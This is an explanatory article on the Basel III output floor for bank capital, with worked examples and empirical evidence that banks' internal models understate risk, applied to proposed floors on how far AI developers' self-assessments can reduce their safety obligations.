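# Floors on how far AI developers' self-assessments can reduce default obligations

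## Default rules, self-assessment and the idea of a floor

Some safety rules let a firm argue that it needs less protection than the rule would normally require. A floor limits how far that argument can reduce the requirement. The best-known example is the output floor, an international banking rule. Banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, but the output floor keeps the result from falling too far below the amount given by the regulator's own tables. AI rules raise a similar question, because a developer's assessment of its own model can determine which safeguards it must apply.

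### Bank capital and one loan

A bank funds its lending partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. When borrowers fail to repay, capital absorbs the loss. Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital, and more of it for riskier lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards, which national authorities then put into law. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that a bank multiplies each loan or other exposure by a risk weight. The results add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWAs), and required capital is a percentage of that total. The Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the basic minimum at 8%, before buffers are added.

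Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights. The Basel Committee's (2025) tables give a weight of 30% to an ordinary home loan of between 60% and 80% of the property's value. A €200,000 loan on a home worth €280,000 therefore counts as €60,000 of RWAs and needs €4,800 of capital. The same sum lent to a large company without a credit rating has a weight of 100% and needs €16,000.

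Now suppose the bank has an internal model, its own statistical model of how often borrowers default and how much the bank loses when they do. In the bank's records, borrowers like this one nearly always repay, and the model produces a weight of 12% (a figure invented for this example). RWAs fall to €24,000 and required capital to €1,920, so the €4,800 that used to support one such loan now supports two and a half.

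Regulators had two main reasons to allow this: accuracy and incentives. Under a 30% weight, a bank faces the same requirement for a borrower with a secure job and large savings as for one who is a missed pay cheque away from default, provided both loans are the same share of the property's value. Acosta-Smith, Bassanin and Sabuga (2026), in *Macroeconomic dynamics of the output floor*, point out that banks are closest to the loans and have detailed information about them. A bank that can get a lower requirement by measuring risk well also has a reason to build good measurement systems. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, note that the standardised approach has no such effect.

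Banks have no automatic right to use internal models. Most banks in the world use the standardised approach, and a country that permits no internal models still complies with the Basel standards. Where models are permitted, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to use them. In the euro area, this approval comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which also investigates models already in use and monitors them continuously.

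In addition to this supervision, the output floor requires a bank's total RWAs to be at least 72.5% of the standardised figure. If the home loan were the bank's entire business, the floor would put RWAs at €43,500 and required capital at €3,480. The model would still reduce required capital by €1,320, compared with €2,880 without the floor.

### The same structure in AI rules

An AI rule can have the same parts. Its default obligations are the safeguards, tests or reports required of a developer unless it shows that less is enough. A self-assessment is the developer's own judgement of how risky its model or system is. Relief is the reduction in default obligations that the developer gets based on its self-assessment. A floor is the minimum share or set of those obligations that remains whatever the result of the self-assessment.

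*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), describes a design of this general type. Under it, developers whose models pass a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, must carry out extensive risk assessments. The outcome determines whether they face additional requirements, and a sufficiently favourable one could in principle remove them all. Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act has a related mechanism that lets a provider conclude that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk.

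An invented case shows what a floor would add. Suppose a rule requires 1,000 hours of testing by outside experts before a developer releases a powerful model. The developer assesses its model and concludes that 200 hours would do. With no floor, and a regulator who accepts the argument, it owes 200. With a floor at 60% of the default it owes 600, and the floor is binding, because the self-assessed figure lies below it. Had the developer argued for 700 hours, it would owe 700 and the floor would make no difference. In general:

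obligation owed = max(S, f × D)

Here D is the default obligation, S is the amount the developer judges sufficient in its self-assessment, and f is the floor as a share of the default. A developer can reduce its obligation by at most (1 − f) × D, or 400 hours in this case.

The formula still lets the developer's own judgement decide the number of hours, whether that is between 600 and 1,000 or higher. The developer can also keep using its assessment for its own decisions. The ECB applies a comparable idea to changes in banks' models. Under rules effective from 1 October 2026, a bank can start using a materially changed model soon after applying. But the ECB caps any capital benefit until it has examined the model on site, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes*.

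A percentage floor suits obligations that can be measured in quantities, such as hours of testing. It makes little sense to require 60 per cent of a duty to report serious incidents, so the floor for duties like that would have to be a list of duties that no self-assessment can shorten.

### The argument for a floor

The case for a floor depends on four premises:

1. Those who gain from a low estimate of risk tend to produce one.
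2. Case-by-case review does not fully correct this.
3. The default is sound enough, and measurable enough, to serve as the reference.
4. The protection gained is worth the burden on developers whose low estimates are right.

Incentives can bias a self-assessment without anyone lying. A risk estimate involves many choices, such as which years of data to use or how to treat events that have never happened, and several answers are usually defensible. A firm that saves money by choosing the favourable answer will probably choose it often. The Basel Committee said in 2017 that banks have incentives to minimise risk weights when their own models determine their capital requirements. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, expects the same of AI companies under a scoring scheme, since they could improve their scores without reducing the underlying risk. Reputation, legal liability and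 the worries of a company's own staff push the other way. But the pressure to correct underestimates may well be weaker for AI developers than for banks, because a bank's losses fall first on its shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people with no connection to the developer.

If regulators reliably caught biased estimates, a floor would add cost and little else. Arnal and Lannoo argue that bank regulators do not, because material differences between banks' results persisted even after intensive review of the models. They therefore consider an overall backstop necessary alongside review. AI regulators might do worse because they have less to check estimates against. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a field with little historical data, where outside researchers lack access to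 the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and developers themselves cannot fully explain how their systems work. However, only a few companies build frontier models, so a well-staffed regulator could examine each company very closely. The ECB, by contrast, supervises just over 100 banks, each with many portfolios. The banking experience is a reason to doubt that review will be enough for AI, but it does not settle the question.

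The premise about the default looks the hardest to carry over to AI. A floor at 60% of the default is only as good as the default. Banks have a detailed table of weights that measures everything in money, yet Arnal and Lannoo accept that standardised weights can overstate some risks and understate others. In AI, *From Principles to Rules* said in 2024 that it was still unclear what requirements frontier developers should face. If the default is badly chosen, a floor imposes the mistake on every developer, including those whose own assessments were better than the rule. Hours of testing, security controls and limits on access are also hard to add up because they have no common unit, and Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet's accounting identity to audit.

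A floor also burdens developers whose self-assessments were right. If 12% was the correct weight for the home loan, the floor makes the bank hold €1,560 more capital than the risk justifies. If 200 hours of testing were enough, the developer pays for another 400 hours that find nothing, and the experts doing that work could have been testing a more dangerous model. A binding floor weakens one of the original reasons for allowing self-assessment, because once a developer is down to 600 hours, better evidence of safety can't reduce its obligation any further.

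Whether the protection is worth the extra testing depends on how often low estimates are wrong and how much harm follows when they are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the extra testing costs €1 million per model and would prevent €100 million of harm each time a low estimate is wrong. The floor then saves more than it costs if more than one in a hundred of the low estimates it catches are wrong. Nobody has such figures for frontier AI. The calculation also assumes that the extra testing would find the problem, which depends on whether the default is any good.

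Someone can reject part of this argument and still want limits on self-assessment. For example, a critic who thinks AI safeguards can't be added up could favour a short list of duties that nobody can waive. But a critic who trusts case-by-case review would probably rather spend the money on more reviewers.

### Published proposals for AI

No AI law or published proposal appears to set a floor as a percentage of default obligations. The closest thing is Mehta's paper, which borrows the output floor by name. It sets out a scheme for the models that AI companies use inside their own organisations, starting as a voluntary pilot in the United States. Each model gets a score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, which is a rough measure of how much damage it could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend:

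score = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is a factor from 0 to 1 for how autonomously the model can act, and R is a similar factor for how many systems and users it can reach. Higher scores bring stricter controls, including network isolation, restrictions on tools and independent audits. The requirements can also rise based on how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how stable its safety behaviour is.

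In Mehta's worked example, a hypothetical model has training compute of 3 × 10^26 operations, an autonomy factor of 0.70 and a reach factor of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25. A lab choosing its own factors could choose low ones, so Mehta proposes standardised factor tables, "serving as an output floor", with rules clear enough that any trained evaluator would assign the same values. The lab would disclose both its own score and the standardised one, so that outsiders could see the gap. Third parties could audit the factors, and material misreporting would bring penalties.

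The proposal's floor is incomplete, because Mehta does not say how far a lab's own score may fall below the standardised one. If it may not fall below it at all, the scheme is stricter than Basel's, since a lab's own assessment could never reduce its obligations. Suppose instead that the scheme used Basel's floor of 72.5%, and that the tables produced the factors in the worked example while the lab argued for 0.40 and 0.05. The lab's own score would be 6 × 10^24, and the floor would raise it to about 2.3 × 10^25, nearly four times as much. Whether the lab then owed more safeguards would depend on where the scheme's tiers began. Mehta's illustrative top tier starts at 5 × 10^25, above both scores.

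Two other rules in the paper also limit what a favourable assessment can achieve. Mehta sets a small minimum on the reach factor for any model above a certain capability, because otherwise a powerful model in a sealed environment would score almost zero. This floor on one input would apply even if everyone agreed that the model currently had no reach. The scheme also uses the cautious end of a factor's range when a lab has disclosed too little to determine its value. In the worked example, this raises autonomy to 0.85 and reach to 0.25, which doubles the score to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the top tier. A lab can avoid that penalty by disclosing more, but disclosure could not bring its score below a true output floor. Mehta presents all the thresholds as illustrations, and the paper contains no experiments.

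Touzet and colleagues take a different lesson from banking and neighbouring fields. They sketch a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds fixed in advance. Such a threshold sets no minimum for a developer's obligations, because any estimate that survives the audit and falls below the threshold passes. But they also argue that AI should combine risk estimates with fixed requirements, as all five of the industries they survey do. A fixed requirement that applied regardless of the estimate would work much like a floor in the form of a list.

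*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former investment-bank trader, proposes bank-style capital requirements for AI companies. Companies would hold reserves in proportion to the risk of misalignment, from 1–3% of a model's revenue for narrow systems with formally verified outputs to 20–35% or more for powerful systems whose reasoning nobody can check. Even developers of the safest systems would have to hold some reserve. But the author wants independent researchers to produce or check the risk measures, so developers' own estimates would have little influence on the reserve.

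## How the Basel output floor works

A bank that uses internal models has to calculate its RWAs twice. One total comes from the approaches it normally uses, which may combine its own models with standard weights. The other comes from standardised approaches alone. The rule is then:

counted RWAs = max(RWAs by approved approaches, 0.725 × RWAs by standardised approaches only)

Both totals cover credit risk (borrowers failing to repay), market risk (losses on things the bank trades) and operational risk (losses from misconduct, failed systems or outside events). The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* includes a worked example for a bank that models two of its three classes of loans and other assets:

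| | Approved approaches | Standardised approaches only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset class A | 45 | 80 |
| Asset class B | 5 | 32 |
| Asset class C (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| *Credit risk (A + B + C)* | *62* | *124* |
| Market risk | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (not modelled) | 12 | 12 |
| **Total RWAs** | **76** | **140** |

The bank's model cuts class A by 44% and class B by 84%. Class C stays at 12 because the bank has no model for it. The market risk figure halves. Operational risk is the same in both columns because Basel no longer lets banks model it. Misconduct fines and similar losses proved hard to predict, so in 2017 the Basel Committee replaced the models with one formula that combines a measure of the bank's income with its losses over ten years.

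The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. Because that is more than 76, the bank uses 101.5, and at the 8% minimum it needs 8.12 of capital. It would need 6.08 without the floor and 11.2 without models. The floor therefore reduces the amount the bank saves by using models from 5.12 to 3.08. That is 27.5% of 11.2, the largest share any bank can save this way.

The higher figure also replaces the bank's RWAs in other rules. Banks need a buffer of 2.5% of RWAs on top of the minimum, and in the example the floor raises that buffer from 1.9 to about 2.5. In the EU, the largest global banks must also have capital and certain loss-absorbing debts worth 18% of the same total. The BBA (2015), then the trade association for UK banks, had asked the Committee to make the floor a separate capital requirement that left reported RWAs unchanged, so that buffers and other requirements would not rise with it. The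 Committee chose to replace RWAs instead, so a binding floor costs banks considerably more than the 8% minimum alone would.

### When the floor binds

In the example the floor binds easily, because the approved total is only 54% of the standardised one. But parts of the bank that have no model count in full on both sides, and this changes how far the models themselves can go. Let M be the RWAs that come from models, D the standardised figure for the same business, and N the RWAs of everything the bank does not model. The floor binds when:

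M + N < 0.725 × (D + N)

which is the same as:

M < 0.725 × D − 0.275 × N

If the bank models everything, N is zero and the models can reduce RWAs to 72.5% of the standardised figure before the floor binds. Each unit of unmodelled RWAs lets the modelled part fall by another 0.275. In the example, M is 52, D is 116 and N is 24, so the floor binds once the modelled part drops below 77.5. That is 67% of its standardised figure, so the models could cut RWAs on the business they cover by a third before the floor binds.

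Figures for real banks are closer to the threshold. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), worked out the effect of a 72.5% floor on the country's six largest banks in OSFI's *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note*. The amounts below are in billions of Canadian dollars for the second quarter of 2024, and the percentages follow from them:

| Bank | Approved approaches | Standardised only | Approved as share of standardised | RWAs added by the floor |
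| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of Montreal | 418 | 633 | 66% | 21 |
| Scotiabank | 450 | 694 | 65% | 31 |
| CIBC | 327 | 492 | 66% | 7 |
| National Bank | 136 | 200 | 68% | 5 |
| Royal Bank | 654 | 965 | 68% | 21 |
| TD | 603 | 865 | 70% | 0 |

For Scotiabank, the extra RWAs would lower the ratio of its highest-quality capital to RWAs by 0.86 percentage points. The floor adds nothing for TD, even though its 70% in the table is below 72.5%, because OSFI adjusts for loan-loss allowances, the money banks have already set aside for loans they expect to go bad. OSFI multiplies allowances by 12.5, because at a requirement of 8% one dollar of capital supports $12.50 of RWAs, and subtracts the result before comparing the totals. For TD, this takes about 75 off the standardised total and only about 12 off the other total. The floor then comes to roughly 573, below the other total's adjusted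 value of about 590. The UK's version of the formula has a similar correction. The simple formula is good enough for understanding the rule, but it can give the wrong answer for a bank near the threshold.

The floor can also bind on the same bank in some years and not in others. Models use a bank's past losses as an input, so modelled RWAs tend to fall after good years and rise in a downturn, while standardised weights change much less. In a stylised example from OSFI, the standardised weight for home loans stays at 20% and the modelled weight moves between 14% and slightly over 20%. If a bank made only these loans, the floor would be at 14.5% and would bind only in the calmest years. OSFI regards this as one of the floor's benefits, because requirements that fall less in good times don't have to rise as much in bad ones.

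### One floor for the whole bank

The Basel Committee could have applied the floor separately to each type of risk or each class of assets. The result in its example would differ under each design.

With one floor on the total, the bank counts 101.5. With a separate floor for each type of risk, credit risk would count as 89.9 (72.5% of 124), market risk as 2.9 and operational risk as its full 12, which makes 104.8. The difference of 3.3 comes entirely from operational risk, because a floor on the total requires only 72.5% of that 12, or 8.7, and the other 3.3 helps offset the low credit-risk figures. Separate floors for each asset class would bring the total to 108.1, because class C's unmodelled 12 could no longer help offset the low figures for classes A and B.

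These differences are small, but because the floor applies to the total, it can fail to limit one very optimistic model. Suppose the same bank modelled only class B. Its approved total would be 113, well above 101.5, so the floor would not bind even though class B would count as 5 instead of the standardised 32. Only other rules, such as the minimum values Basel sets for some model inputs, could prevent a cut that large.

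William Coen, then the Basel Committee's secretary general, gave simplicity as the reason for accepting this. In *Regulatory equivalence and the global regulatory system* (2017), he described the aggregate floor as the simplest design the Committee had considered. The Committee was still deciding on the percentage, somewhere around 70–75%.

Some of the BBA's member banks preferred an aggregate floor, which would be easy to apply and compare and would recognise that a bank's different risks do not all cause losses at the same time. Others preferred a floor for each type of risk, partly because regulators could set each one without working out how the risks were related. The association opposed floors by asset class, arguing that standardised weights estimate total losses while the credit-risk models estimate only unexpected losses beyond the normal level, so the two are not directly comparable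 within a single asset class.

The BBA was lobbying for its members, but its point about comparability seems right. If standard weights are too high for one class and too low for another, the errors may partly cancel across a large and varied bank, whereas class-by-class floors would impose each overestimate separately. A specialist lender with one kind of loan benefits much less.

Aggregation also works better for capital than it would for many AI safeguards. Capital that a bank holds against operational risk can absorb a loss on a mortgage, but testing a model cannot stop someone from stealing it. A floor on a developer's total obligations would still let the developer do all the required testing and very little of the required security work, unless something else prevented it.

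### Keeping models out of the reference figure

The floor would achieve little if a bank's own estimates could lower the standardised total, so the Basel Committee lists five model-based approaches that banks may not use to calculate it, including the main ones for credit and market risk. The ban also covers indirect use. For example, some methods base the requirement for a bank's investment in a fund on the assets the fund owns. For the floor, the bank must apply standardised credit-risk weights to those assets, even if it normally uses its own model for them.

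Governments can still make the floor easier to meet by lowering the standardised figure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), banks with internal models can temporarily use lower weights for some loans when they calculate the floor, including loans to companies that have no external credit rating but are investment grade, meaning they have a low risk of default. Member states can allow similar treatment for low-risk home loans. The UK also lets banks with permission to use credit-risk models apply alternative weights to some unrated companies.

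This kind of relief leaves the headline percentage at 72.5% but lowers the floor itself. If special weights reduced the standardised total in the Basel example from 140 to 130, the floor would drop from 101.5 to 94.25, or about 67% of the original total. Among the EU reform options under debate in 2026, making the transitional relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026).

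### Running and publishing both calculations

A bank has to calculate both totals every year to find out whether the floor binds. The two calculations need different data, so the bank cannot simply multiply its loans by a second set of weights. In the EU, banks with internal models do most of the corporate lending. The standardised approach to these loans relies on outside credit ratings, which most EU companies do not seek. Lawmakers gave this lack of ratings as the reason for the temporary relief on unrated companies.

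EU banks report their totals before and after the floor to their supervisors. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has clarified that the figures for each type of risk in the reporting template are from before the floor and add up to the un-floored total. In the Basel example, a supervisor would see 62, 2 and 12, their total of 76, and the floored total of 101.5. The extra 25.5 is not assigned to any type of risk or loan, so a bank that wants to charge the cost to particular business lines has to decide for itself how to divide it.

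Basel's disclosure standards also require banks to publish a comparison of the two totals. Outsiders can use this to check how much a bank gains from its models, whether or not the floor binds. OSFI built its estimates for the six Canadian banks from public disclosures and regulatory data on its website, so anyone could have done the same calculation. Investors and supervisors can use a wide gap to decide where to ask questions, though it does not prove that a model is wrong, because the bank may have unusually safe borrowers. The similar disclosure that Mehta proposes for AI labs could be useful even without a floor.

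### Groups and subsidiaries

Large banks are usually groups of companies, so the rule has to specify which of them must meet the floor. In the EU, the floor applies to the group as a whole and to the individual banks within it, unless a member state uses an exemption. The formula is in Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, where RWAs are called the "total risk exposure amount".

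The floor's effect depends on whether it applies to a banking group as a whole or to each bank in it. In a hypothetical group of two banks, one has RWAs of 50 using models and 100 using standardised approaches. The other uses no models and has RWAs of 100. The group's RWAs under its approved approaches total 150, which is above its floor of 145 (72.5% of 200), so the floor does not bind. If the first bank has to meet the floor by itself, it must count RWAs of 72.5 instead of 50. The unmodelled business of one subsidiary can therefore offset low estimates in another only when the floor applies only at group level.

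EU lawmakers wanted capital to be available in the parts of a banking group where savers might need it, but they accepted that a country could protect savers in other ways. A member state may therefore exempt a bank from the floor if its parent is in the same country and meets the floor for the whole group. The exemption does not cover a subsidiary whose parent is in another member state. This distinction makes sense because such a subsidiary could fail and leave its own country to deal with the failure.

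The UK applies the floor more selectively. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies it to UK groups as a whole, to banks that are not part of a group, and to ring-fenced banks, which are the legally separate parts of large groups that hold ordinary customers' deposits. A ring-fenced bank with subsidiaries must meet the floor together with them. Other banks in a UK group do not have to meet it individually. The UK arm of a foreign group can also avoid it if the group's home authorities apply the floor. If those authorities have only made specific public proposals to apply it, the UK arm needs the PRA's permission.

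An AI rule would similarly need to specify whether its floor applies to each model or to the developer as a whole. Only a developer-wide floor would let a developer use thorough work on one model to justify very little on another.

### The Basel I floor

Basel II, the Committee's second set of standards, included an earlier floor. It let banks model credit risk to calculate their capital requirements, but those requirements could not fall below 80% of what they would have been under Basel I, the original 1988 rules, which sorted assets into a few broad classes. Banks began using the models for this purpose around 2008. According to Coen, the Committee reaffirmed the 80% figure in 2009.

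Countries applied this floor inconsistently, partly because they interpreted the requirement differently, according to the Basel Committee. EU law, for example, treated the floor as a separate capital requirement and left reported RWAs unchanged, a design the BBA later wanted to keep. Canada set its floor at 90% rather than 80%. Two banks with identical loans could therefore get different results under what was meant to be a single international limit.

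The reference was also out of date. Many countries and banks no longer used Basel I for anything except the floor. Basel I also distinguished little between risks. It treated safe corporate borrowers like risky ones, so a bank with safe borrowers could hit the floor. The Basel Committee's *Capital floors* (2014) proposed a new floor with revised standardised approaches as the reference, and this became the output floor in 2017. Before it took effect, Canada moved to an interim floor in 2018, set at 70–75% of a credit-risk figure from the newer Basel II tables.

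The old floor lasted about a decade before the standard it referred to became a serious problem. AI capabilities and safety methods change much faster than bank lending, so a floor that refers to a fixed list of tests could become outdated within a year or two. Whoever sets such a floor would have to keep updating the default obligations it is based on.

### Where the floor applies in late 2026

According to the Basel Committee (2025), the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. Countries are phasing it in at different speeds, so the floor was not necessarily 72.5% in all of them.

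The EU has applied the floor since January 2025 and is raising the percentage in steps. In the UK, the floor starts at 60% on 1 January 2027 and reaches the full 72.5% in 2030. The PRA's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026), which contains the final UK rules, presents the floor partly as a way to make competition fairer between banks that use internal models and banks that don't. US regulators published a proposal in March 2026.

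Canada started earlier, introducing the output floor at 65% in 2023 with a plan to reach 72.5% by 2026. In February 2025, OSFI's *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions* deferred further increases until further notice, leaving the floor at 67.5%. Banks will get at least two years' notice before it rises again. OSFI's *Final Capital Adequacy Requirements Guideline (2026)* confirmed the deferral.

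Those five percentage points make a large difference. On the six banks' mid-2024 figures, a floor of 72.5% would have added about $85 billion to their combined RWAs. A floor of 67.5% would have added roughly zero, with only Scotiabank close to the threshold.

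## Whether banks' own models understate risk

The first two premises of the case for a floor are that self-interest pushes risk estimates down and that review does not fully correct them. Researchers can test both on banks, because banks' models have been in use for nearly twenty years and enough borrowers default each year to check the estimates.

This research finds that banks' models disagree with each other and that they err on the low side, two findings that people often confuse. Suppose one bank puts a company's chance of defaulting within a year at 1% and another puts it at 3%. At least one estimate is wrong, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the first is too low or the second too high.

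A floor is better suited to correcting models that consistently understate risk than models that merely disagree with each other. If models overstated risk as often as they understated it, a floor would raise the lowest results and leave the highest alone, so banks as a group would hold more capital than their risks justified.

### How far banks' models disagree

The widest gaps appear in banks' real loan books. According to Arnal and Lannoo, a 2016 Basel Committee study found that banks' average risk weights ranged from 5% to 80% for home loans and from 11% to 82% for credit cards and similar revolving credit. At the 8% minimum, a €200,000 home loan would need €800 of capital at the lowest weight and €12,800 at the highest. But the banks had different borrowers. A bank that lends small amounts against expensive houses ought to have a much lower weight than one that lends nearly the full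 price to borrowers with unsteady jobs, so the range alone doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the models.

Regulators can compare banks' models by having every bank assess the same portfolio, so that differences in the results don't come from differences in the banks' loans. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee asked 32 international banking groups to rate a common set of governments, banks and companies, and expressed the results as capital ratios around a benchmark of 10%. The models of 22 groups would have put the ratio within one percentage point of the benchmark. The outliers were up to two points away in either direction.

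A two-point difference in a capital ratio is large. A bank with €10 of capital and €100 of risk-weighted assets (RWAs) has a ratio of 10%. With the same capital, it would report 12% if its model lowered RWAs to about €83, and 8% if its model raised them to €125. The bank with the strictest model could therefore need 50% more capital than the bank with the most lenient one for identical borrowers.

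The same-portfolio method works without data on defaults, which makes it useful for borrowers that almost never default, such as governments. An AI regulator could copy it by asking several teams to assess the same model. However, the method only measures how far each bank's estimates are from the others'. If all 32 groups had underestimated risk by the same amount, their estimates would have matched. Plosser and Santos (2014) also point out, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, that once banks expect regulators to compare them, they may report what they think the other banks will report instead of what they believe about the borrower.

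Syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, allow the same comparison with real borrowers. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Board studied nine banks that held shares in the same loans. The banks' estimates of the probability of default differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Much of this disagreement would therefore partly cancel out across a bank's loans, and a floor on the total would do little to reduce it.

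Some disagreement among banks about a borrower's risk may also be reasonable. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used US supervisory data to trace this disagreement to banks' models, incentives and access to private information. They also found that borrowers paid significantly higher interest when lenders disagreed more for these reasons, after accounting for other measures of risk. Lenders seem to treat such borrowers as a real source of uncertainty.

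### Evidence that the estimates were too low

The best evidence of bias comes from Germany. When Basel II took effect there in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data opted for internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank estimated default probabilities both for loans whose capital requirements depended on those estimates and for loans whose requirements did not.

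Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. They studied companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one that had already moved its loan to the new system and one that was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the first could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

For the same company in the same year, a bank whose estimate determined its capital requirement put the chance of default 22–29% lower than a bank whose estimate did not. If the second bank put it at 0.38%, the first would have put it at roughly 0.27–0.30%. This reduced the implied capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%, less than the reduction in the estimate, because risk weights rise less than proportionally with the default probability.

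Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual default rates. Loans under the models defaulted more often than the banks had estimated, while the same banks' estimates for their other loans did not have the same downward bias. Using actual default rates would have raised required capital on the modelled loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks also charged higher interest on the modelled loans, which suggests that the people setting prices knew these borrowers were riskier than the reported figures implied.

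The 76% figure deserves less weight than the same-company comparison. It depends on how many borrowers defaulted between 2008 and 2012, and a recession in that period may have raised the number, although the shortfall appeared in every year. A recession can't explain why two banks gave different estimates for the same company at the same time.

A more serious concern is that banks might have started by moving the portfolios for which their models gave the lowest figures. But supervisors required them to start with models that had performed well, which should have made the early estimates better than average. Among loans that were all under the new system, estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, even for the same company in the same period. The order of approval is unlikely to explain this difference.

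The underestimation of risk was concentrated in new lending. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing customers, since a loan's estimated default probability did not change significantly when it moved to the new system. An inspector who looked only for altered numbers might have found nothing wrong. The paper compares the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it, and says explicitly that it is not about fraud.

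Plosser and Santos found a similar link with incentives in the United States. They studied 15 large banks and nearly 15,000 syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimated default probability with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, about a tenth of the 0.7% median.

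Low risk estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so they cannot have caused the low ratios. The link between low capital and low estimates also held within individual banks over time, so a fixed difference in banks' attitudes to risk can't explain it. The link was at least as strong among the banks that arranged the loans, which have less freedom to stay out, so it probably didn't arise because banks chose to join loans they were unusually optimistic about. Default probabilities from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates those banks charged less well, so the estimates seem to have left out things the banks knew.

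This study cannot show that any estimate was too low in absolute terms, because its benchmark is other banks' opinions. Some of the 15 banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements. These banks had a reason to develop models that would give favourable results later, but a weaker reason than the German banks had.

The two studies also conflict on which companies' risk was understated most, with the understatement worst for the safest companies in Germany but larger for riskier ones in the United States. Both papers explain their result by the same curve linking default probabilities to risk weights. Behn and colleagues argue that banks gain most from understating the risk of safe borrowers, because a small change there saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos argue that banks need a bigger change for risky borrowers to save the same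 amount. Because the curve can be used to explain opposite results, each result gives the explanation less support. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, since the US study measures the understatement in percentage points, which will naturally be larger where default is more likely.

In these studies, bias was smaller where outsiders could check the estimate. In the US data, the link between bias and bank capital was weaker for publicly traded borrowers. In Germany, the results were less pronounced for the very few companies rated by an outside agency.

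A third study covers more countries but has weaker evidence about causes. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) followed 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries from 2004 to 2010 and measured how risk-weighted assets changed as a share of total assets when supervisors approved a bank's models. The share fell from 51.5% to 48.6% for the average bank, which raised its reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points.

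That fall alone is weak evidence of bias, because regulators intended internal models to produce somewhat lower requirements on average. The paper lists four possible causes: banks moved into safer assets, they measured risk better, their models contained honest mistakes, or they chose assumptions to save capital. The average effect was no longer statistically significant when the paper controlled for the types of loans each bank held. But few banks published that detail, so this test used only 148 of nearly 600 observations.

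Differences between banks support the fourth cause. Risk-weighted assets fell mainly at banks with little capital. They also fell less in countries with stricter external audits, and more where supervisors had many model-using banks to watch. Honest mistakes should not depend on how closely banks are checked, although good auditors might catch those too. Reported risk usually rose before a bank failed or needed a rescue, but it fell at weakly capitalised banks with approved models.

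Banks have the same incentive to understate trading risk. A bank's trading model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. If losses exceed it far more often, the estimate was too low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used the frequency of these breaches to study whether banks under-report trading risk, and Behn and colleagues cite the paper as confirming their findings in a different setting. This test has an advantage over comparisons between banks because it uses actual losses. But a sudden market crash can also cause a cluster of breaches at a bank whose model was reasonable beforehand.

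### More recent estimates

All of these studies use data from 2013 or earlier. In *Severity over quantity*, an ECB working paper, Beyer and Kund caution that newer rules have replaced the ones behind many of the older results. Later European data look considerably better.

Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, compared 45 EU banks' estimated default probabilities for small and medium-sized companies with actual default rates from 2017 to 2024. On average, the estimates were 1.5 times the actual rates. But at the 10th percentile, a bank's estimate was only about half its actual default rate, and other banks' caution does not protect that bank's depositors.

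The authors therefore tested each rating grade, meaning each group of borrowers to which a bank assigns the same default probability. A grade fails if its default rate reaches this threshold:

threshold = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

PD is the bank's estimated probability of default and n is the number of borrowers. The second term allows for bad luck and shrinks as n grows. For example, with an estimate of 0.83%, the threshold is 1.50% for 500 borrowers and 0.90% for 50,000. A default rate of 0.92% would pass with 500 borrowers and fail with 50,000, even though the bank was wrong by the same amount.

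On this test, grades containing 16.7% of the lending had estimates that were too low. But the test treats each default as independent, when a recession pushes many companies into default together. The share is around 3% in a version that allows for this and for the tendency of bad years to follow each other. The simple test fails too many sound estimates, but correcting it also makes it easier for estimates that are too low to pass.

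Correcting the failed grades would reduce the banks' combined capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points and would barely affect a typical bank. Under the simple test, however, the largest effect on a single bank in one year was more than three percentage points, which would have been a serious problem for that bank.

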